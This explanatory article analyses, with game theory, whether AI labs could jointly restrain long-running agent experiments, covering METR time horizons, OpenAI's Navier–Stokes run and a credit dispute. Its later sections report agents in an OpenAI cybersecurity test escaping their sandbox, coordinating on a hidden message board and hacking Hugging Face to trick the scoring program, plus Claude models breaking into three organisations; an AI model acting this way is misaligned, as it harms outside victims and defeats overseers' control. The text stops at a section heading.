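# Competition between AI labs over long-running agent experiments, and whether joint restraint could hold

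## Long-running agent experiments and the game theory needed to discuss them

In a long-running agent experiment, or agent run for short, one or more AI agents pursue a goal for hours, days or months with little human intervention. The purpose is to show or measure what the agents can do. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to take one action after another towards a goal instead of answering a single question. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

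Agent runs bring a lab attention, revenue and faster research, but they can also go wrong and harm other people. In September 2026, the heads of several rival labs called within days of each other for slower AI development. But Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Whether the labs could all hold back, and keep doing so, is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

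### What sets an agent run apart

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with clear criteria for success that a computer can usually score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a model attempt each task in its collection six separate times, with a limit on the time and the amount of text the model may produce in each attempt. All of the roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in a day, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In an agent run, the work accumulates, so what an agent does on Thursday depends on what it did on Monday, including its mistakes. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

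A training run changes a model by adjusting the numbers inside it. An agent run uses a finished model, and the experimenters vary only its instructions, tools and surroundings. Agents can help build the next model, which is why many proposals to slow AI development are relevant to agent runs even where their wording covers only training.

The line between an experiment and a product is not firm. When a lab sells an agent, the customer sets the goal and wants the work done, whereas in an experiment the lab sets the goal and much of the value lies in the record of what happened. But the same model and software can serve both purposes, so a lab could avoid a limit on experiments by finding a customer for the run.

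### Demonstrations, research runs and internal tests

In the first phase of Project Vend, a well-known public demonstration, Anthropic had one agent run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for a month in 2025. The company wanted to see how a language model performs as an economic agent outside a simulation (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). The agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude nicknamed Claudius, had to keep stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

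In December 2025, *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) described a second phase with three named agents: Claudius, a "CEO" agent to supervise it, and a third agent to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Humans still delivered goods and stacked shelves, and Claudius could not pay for anything without asking a person first. Humans also helped the agents out of trouble. At one point, Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

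The AI Village has run for much longer. AI Digest, a charity rather than a lab, has operated it every weekday since 1 April 2025, currently for four hours a day, and it has grown from four agents to more than 15 (Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*). Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they all share a group chat. The organisers usually set a new goal each Monday, such as putting on an event or selling merchandise, and then send perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. They want to see what agents do with open-ended goals in real settings, which AI Village staff say they cannot learn from standard benchmarks.

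A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a run this long needs some form of memory. After about every 40 actions, a Village agent writes notes on what to remember and starts a fresh session with them. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them. Some information gets lost in the process. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never posts again. The whole project costs on the order of $10,000 a month, so even organizations much smaller than a large company can afford a run like this.

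In research and coding runs, the experimenters want the result as much as the demonstration. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, in a run OpenAI announced that month. Most research use is more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, describes an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once, but people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

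Labs test a model's capabilities internally before the public has access to it, and outsiders hear of these tests mainly when a lab chooses to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had given some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and that this limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). It explained that persistence lets such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something nobody wanted. Long tests are therefore useful, since a short one may end before the failure appears, but they also require caution, as became clear the same month when agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of it and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

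### How long agents can now work unaided

"How long an agent can work" can mean two things, which reports often confuse. Running time is the number of hours an agent keeps going. METR's time horizon, by contrast, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. When it succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than the person.

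The two quantities can differ greatly. When METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the AI Village was already in its fifth month. A run can last almost indefinitely if the agents do many short tasks, keep notes, and some failures are tolerable.

METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. By May the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working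 week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the figures to the news site The Information.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

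A bigger caveat is that METR's time-horizon tasks have mostly been ones that a computer can mark, and agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Figures from inside the labs also suggest that performance depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

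The figures shrink further at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from METR's chart to the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. Naam acknowledges objections, including that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the others. An agent can now do about a week of human labour on well-specified, checkable work, but on ordinary research inside a lab it has roughly even odds of completing a task that would take a person a few hours. People can rely on it without checking only for much shorter research tasks.

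Running time is also an imperfect measure. OpenAI has published a figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays", which is the combined running time of its agents converted into eight-hour days. The Rundown AI points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. Three agents running in parallel for eight hours also add as much to the total as one agent running for 24 hours straight, although the single agent has far longer to go off course.

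### Forms of restraint

Restraint means forgoing, limiting or delaying agent runs, or the development they serve, for the sake of safety. It is unilateral if one lab holds back whatever its rivals do, and coordinated if several labs hold back on condition that the others do too. Some restraint is too mild to count as a sacrifice. For example, Village agents must ask permission before contacting people who have not written to them first. The organisers introduced this rule because the agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be.

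A stricter limit is to cut off live internet access. The agents then work in a closed copy of the world, where their errors are less likely to affect outsiders. The lab can still learn a lot about coding or mathematics this way, but much less about how agents behave among real customers and websites. It also has to keep the agents contained, and they may look for a way out.

The next type of restraint is a cap on the number of agents or on the hours each one runs. If only one of these is capped, a lab can make up for it by increasing the other. A cap on agent-hours, the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one works, would prevent both workarounds. The AI Village uses at least 300 agent-hours a week.

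Outside review before a run is a stronger restraint, because it takes part of the decision away from the lab. A reviewer examines the plan, the safeguards and the model, and the run starts only once the reviewer is satisfied. This delays the lab and requires it to show an outsider what it is about to try.

An even stricter measure is a waiting period before a new model is used to develop its successor. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. During the wait, safety researchers could study the new model while older ones continued the research. Labs give up more by waiting as agents do more of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), and OpenAI aims to have an automated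 AI researcher by March 2028.

The strictest form of restraint is a full pause. Single labs have already paused for short periods. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that it also stopped training its models for a time after the Hugging Face breach. Instead of an industry-wide pause, many who favour restraint would settle for pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work does. Martin attributes this preference to fatalism within the industry. People who believe that somebody will eventually build a technology see an indefinite pause as impractical, and hope at most to slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time.

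All of these measures restrain what a lab runs. A lab can also restrain what it publicises. If it carries out a run without announcing it, it gives up some reputation but keeps the research results, and any danger from the run is just as great. Its rivals may feel less pressure to respond in kind, since they have no headline to match. They may also start to suspect secret runs, and they have less evidence to check whether they are right. In a similar case in November 2026, Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence from its published report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Naam. The redactions limited what outsiders could learn, while the research itself was unaffected.

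### Two labs and four outcomes

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. Here the players are two labs, A and B. Each chooses either to carry out a large agent run or to hold back, without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is the overall value of an outcome to one player. For a lab, that includes revenue, reputation, research speed, and whatever weight the lab gives to the danger to itself and to everyone else.

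These numbers are invented. Suppose each lab gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back. Running an experiment adds 1 to a lab's own payoff, net of the risk it takes on. It subtracts 3 from the other lab's payoff, because that lab loses customers and standing and also faces the danger. Each cell of the table lists lab A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
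| **A runs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by running. If B runs, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by running. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player, so A's best response is to run in both cases. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do. Running is therefore dominant for A, and because the table is symmetrical, it is dominant for B too.

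So both labs run, and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A held back while B kept running, A would drop from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes are not equilibria, because in each of them a lab that is holding back would gain by running. If both hold back, for example, either could go from 3 to 4 by running alone.

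Both labs would rather be in the top left cell, with 3 each, than in the bottom right, with 1 each. That shared preference is not enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires that neither lab could gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. Talking beforehand does not solve the problem by itself. The labs could sincerely agree that holding back is better for both and sign a promise to do it, but unless breaking the promise would hurt the lab that broke it, the payoffs would stay the same. Each lab would still do better by running the experiments, whether or not it expected the other to keep its word.

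The argument rests on the fact that a lab that holds back removes only the danger from its own run. Its rival's run goes ahead regardless, and the lab that held back faces that run from a weaker position. This holds even if the labs are neither greedy nor indifferent to danger, since the payoffs already include their concern for safety.

It does depend on the order of the numbers. A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what both Axios and Martin called the labs' situation in 2026. Now suppose that running alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lab fears an accident more than it values the advantage. A lab's best response is then to hold back if its rival holds back, since 3 is more than 2, but still to run if its rival runs. This game is called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both labs hold back and one in which both run. Which one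 they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

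## What a lab gains by running them

In the invented payoffs above, a lab that ran an experiment gained 1 and its rival lost 3. Real runs bring several kinds of gain, some of which do not harm rivals. A gain is relative if a lab has it only because its rivals do not, such as being first to solve a famous problem. An absolute gain, such as a theorem or a finding about how agents fail, keeps its value even when every rival has it too.

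When one lab does a run, its rival has a reason to hold back if the gains are absolute, but a reason to run too if they are relative. Suppose, again with invented numbers and leaving danger aside, that a run costs 1 and yields a theorem worth 2 to each lab, whoever proves it. If lab B runs, lab A gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by running too, so it holds back. Now suppose that only being first matters, and that it is worth 2 to the winner and −2 to the loser. If B runs and A does not, A gets −2. If both run with equal chances, each expects 0 from the contest and pays the cost of 1, for a total of −1, so A runs. A would also run if B held back, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Both labs therefore run and expect −1 each, when they could have had 0 if both had held back. A contest for first place can thus produce a prisoner's dilemma even when there is no danger.

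### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of how its agents solved the problem. On 1 September, a few days into training a new internal model, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It put agents based on the new model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups were asked to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others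 were asked to find a blowup.

Nearly 100 agents then spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and found a blowup. After that, OpenAI moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result, and used its coding agent Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems and decided where to put the effort.

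The proof shows that a fluid at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force, which is one of the answers the prize rules accept. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

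OpenAI spent more than the prize is worth and does not intend to claim it. The theorem also has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. OpenAI said it released the result to report on its models' progress. It mainly gained reputation, along with a hard test of a new model.

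The absolute gain was real but smaller than the headlines suggested. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone, but stressed that the proof follows a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had already proposed. Two weeks later, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were saying they had learned little from the solution. Much of a proof's value to mathematicians lies in ideas they can reuse, and those take time to extract from a text that agents wrote in days.

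### The dispute over credit

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic. With help from several labs' models, including OpenAI's, they showed that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour that prompted its own run was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

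Buckmaster found the timing suspicious. Hardly anyone else he knew of was trying to get a blowup from a smooth force, and he had been putting drafts of the work into Codex. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used them. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports both sides. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

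The proofs do not settle the question. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said its agents solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. But Scientific American reported that the full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both teams drew heavily on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though, so the similarity could be innocent.

They also disagree about OpenAI's offer to share credit. OpenAI says it proposed a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice pushed to have Alpöge, a rival's employee, removed as an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". If Buckmaster's account is right, OpenAI was willing to share credit with an academic but not with someone from Anthropic, which would make sense if it cared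 about its standing relative to rival labs.

Nobody disputes that a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's run. Sam Altman wrote of that work, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI started before it knew whether the rumour was true. The rumour was false, because the pair had solved a different, related problem, which shows that a lab can respond to a rival's move that never took place.

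### What waiting would have cost

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released their own proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean version. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their paper still needs work before it reads like a professional proof. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's because the fluid blows up with no outside force. It would also have answered the prize question by itself, since a force of zero counts as smooth.

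If OpenAI had waited eleven weeks, it would probably have lost first place. The delay would have mattered much less for mathematics, because a stronger theorem would have arrived about ten weeks after the weaker one actually appeared. This assumes that the pair would have finished in November anyway, but they may have worked faster because OpenAI had beaten them, or learned something from its proof. Still, they were already close in September, when the mathematics blog Quomodocumque relayed Tao's view that their method did not seem far, in principle, from a Navier–Stokes blowup.

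Buckmaster and Alpöge did wait, and they were worse off for it. They had a computer-checked Euler proof on 22 August and meant to spend longer on a version that people could read. When word of their progress leaked, they had to publish "far earlier than planned", as Tao (2026) put it, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". They kept the credit for their Euler result, which OpenAI acknowledges, but OpenAI got most of the attention. Anthropic had less at stake because the two were collaborating privately, not on its behalf.

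The race also reduced the absolute gain. Readers got a worse paper than the pair had planned. Live Science quotes Tao warning that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to get there first. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, credit and shared understanding (Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

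### Customers, investors and recruits

Revenue rises quickly when capability improves, though the evidence is more about new models than demonstrations. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in part of one quarter, to over $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Anthropic's rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Willison (2026) collected these Financial Times figures in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. As that title suggests, customers do not always choose the most capable model. Both labs grew over the same summer, so one lab's new customers need not come from another lab, and part of this gain is absolute.

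A run can also deter customers. According to Axios, the central issue in the Navier–Stokes dispute was whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who suspects the lab might try to reach the result first has good reason to take their drafts elsewhere.

The link to investors is plausible but poorly documented. In June 2026 Anthropic published evidence that its models were speeding up its research, shortly after filing confidentially to list its shares. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* connects the two, but the timing alone does not show that Anthropic published with investors in mind.

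Recruitment is closer to zero-sum, because a researcher who joins one lab has usually left another. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic and took two colleagues with him. Turing Post reports that before Jumper left, Google had moved him to a team trying to catch up with rivals in coding agents. Fortune (2026) describes a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind. An impressive scientific run might therefore help a lab attract scientists, but Jumper's case suggests that competition over agents can also drive them away if the lab takes them off the work they came to do.

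### Faster AI research

A faster research programme could be worth far more than any of these, because it would help a lab build every later model. It is also harder to measure. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

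IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, then grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of the task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no kind of work was fully autonomous. Since Claude rated its own role, the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact share.

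How much AI speeds up research depends on both the share of the work it affects and how much faster that share becomes. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Applying this to Anthropic's percentages assumes that they are shares of working time, which they may not be. Even if the 26% that Claude led took no time at all, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. These results are consistent with Anthropic's own estimate, in its August risk report, that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

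Google DeepMind's evidence points to a smaller effect. In September, AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes, but only 11.9% of the bundles of changes that staff submitted were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction (虎嗅网's *AI 开始"自我改进"，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026)). In October, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the unusual strength of a new model to more computing power and organisational investment.

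Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). His statement and the October report's could both be true despite the apparent reversal, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so he was partly describing work that the report did not cover. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) also points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

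AI could also be contributing a lot even if progress stays steady. If each improvement takes more experiments and computing power than the last, a lab may need AI's help just to keep up its pace. On the other hand, the interview was good publicity for the lab and the October finding was not, which is a reason to give the finding more weight. Experts disagreed about the underlying question well before these figures existed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

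Even a modest speed-up matters when labs compete. A lab that works 1.35 times as fast as its rival does in a year what takes the rival about 16 months. If both labs speed up equally, neither gains an advantage over the other, though both get better models sooner. Kavukcuoglu linked self-improvement to a relative gain, DeepMind's better standing among its competitors (Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). A rival that believes him has a reason to respond, even if DeepMind's own index shows no acceleration.

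### Knowledge of how agents fail

Labs also learn from runs how agents fail, and some failures are so rare that they show up only after a great deal of running. IT之家 reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000. That is over 20,000 blocked actions in a month. At the same rate, a test with 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of producing even one blocked action.

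This knowledge is the clearest absolute gain. When OpenAI published the failures of its long-running model in July, other labs could write tests for the same failures without repeating the run. OpenAI lost none of the benefit, and no rival had to respond. Each lab has a reason to let others pay for such work, as with the theorem in the example above, so competition may produce too little of it. Outside funding is one remedy. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and partners announced $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many agents.

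A lab that knows why its agents fail can sell more reliable ones. If it keeps that knowledge to itself, it gains an advantage over its rivals from a finding that could have helped everyone.

### If nobody could be told

The evidence suggests that a ban on announcing results would not stop most agent runs, because labs benefit from the work even without publicity. More than 30,000 agents were working at once on research and engineering inside Anthropic as of August 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*. That is about three times as many as worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, and most of what they do never reaches the public. At Google DeepMind, agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026)).

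Publicity has more influence on the spectacular runs. OpenAI would have had reason to test its new model on hard mathematics even without publicity, and it would have learned a lot from the Euler result, which took about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes effort may have used as many as 880,000, if all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours. It is hard to see why a lab would devote that many agent-hours to a theorem with no practical use, within days of hearing a rumour, if it could never tell anyone it had succeeded.

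## Who pays when a run goes wrong

The example of two labs competing to prove a theorem did not include danger. When a run goes wrong, the lab that chose to start it may bear all of the loss or hardly any. A risk is private if only the lab that ran the agents loses, for example because the agents delete its data. A risk is shared if all labs lose, whichever of them caused the accident. This could happen in a disaster, or if a government restricts the whole industry after one lab's mistake. A third-party risk falls on outsiders, such as a company whose website the agents break into. A single accident can cause all three kinds of loss.

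### Why a lab does too many runs

Suppose two labs each decide how many runs to do in a year (the numbers are again invented). A lab does its most valuable run first and gains 10 from it, and each further run brings 2 less than the one before. Every run has a one-in-ten chance of an accident. If an accident happens, the lab responsible loses 10, both labs lose a further 20 each, and outsiders lose 40. So for each run, the lab that does it loses 1 + 2 = 3 on average, its rival loses 2 and outsiders lose 4. The table subtracts these losses from the gain.

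| Run | Gain to the lab | Net for that lab | Net for both labs | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Fifth | 2 | −1 | −3 | −7 |

A lab that counts only its own losses does four runs, since the fourth still leaves it 1 better off. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop after the first. Even a careful lab that knows the odds exactly can do too many runs, because two-thirds of the expected loss falls on others, which economists call an externality. A lab that cares about outsiders would count part of their loss of 4 as its own, and might do fewer runs.

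Shared risk gives the labs a reason to hold back together. If each gives up its fourth run, each loses 1 but avoids the loss of 2 that its rival's fourth run would have caused, so both end up 1 better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because either lab would do better still by keeping its fourth run while the other gave up its own.

Two selfish labs have nothing to gain from an agreement to protect outsiders. If each also gave up its third run, it would lose 3 and save only 2, so both would prefer to carry on, even though each of those runs harms outsiders by 4.

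A large enough shared risk can restrain a lab even without an agreement. If an accident cost each lab 60 instead of 20, a run would cost the lab that did it 7, and that lab would stop after two runs whatever its rival did. The threat of a crackdown matters partly because it turns harm to outsiders into a loss for every lab.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that there were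 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but some found a way to exchange messages and get online, and began looking for help with the test in other companies' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many took part. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

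ExploitGym was a benchmark in which each agent was supposed to attempt its own task and stop. The agents instead pooled their work, which made the benchmark much closer to a single long run. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the program lacked the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not raise their scores.

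Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### Who was harmed, and who noticed

Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. The agents also got into four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

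Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July, a week after the worst of it.

By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a group of machines. That activity, rather than the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. A company's security tools monitor its own network, so a lab is likely to notice harm to itself sooner than harm to outsiders, even if it cares about both.

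### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

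OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not using them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The purpose of the test explains why OpenAI removed safeguards that would have held the models back, but not why it ran the test without monitors, since a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have made the models look less capable.

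OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A lab pays the full cost of monitoring, but companies like Hugging Face get some of the benefit, so the lab has a reason to monitor less than it should.

OpenAI's own interests should have been enough to make it act on the warnings, because the agents were damaging its systems too. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not realise what the message board meant, although another team had seen it in May. This looks more like poor communication than a decision to let others bear the risk. Making labs pay for harm to outsiders would give them a reason to communicate better, but it would not prevent every such mistake.

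### What the incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI shut down the research model and rebuilt the compromised systems. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and many other research jobs had to wait until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI has not given a total figure, but describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

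OpenAI also slowed down because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the most dangerous level on its scale of cybersecurity capability. It would probably have tightened its security for Astra even without the incident, so only part of what it lost in the slowdown was due to the incident. OpenAI was soon competing again. It started the Navier–Stokes run less than a week after publishing its account of the attack.

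Most of this spending made future accidents less likely, and so protected outsiders as well as OpenAI. But pausing a training run does not repay Hugging Face for investigating and cleaning up after the attack.

OpenAI's accident also created work for its rival Anthropic, which responded with a large review of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In one case, Fortune (2026) reports, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a company's system, and stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. In another, software that Claude had published ended up on 15 real systems.

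Anthropic then paused some of its own training and moved teams to security work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes. OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic to look for failures of its own, and it was mostly dealing with those, so not all of this disruption should be counted as a burden that OpenAI's accident placed on other labs.

### Claude on real websites

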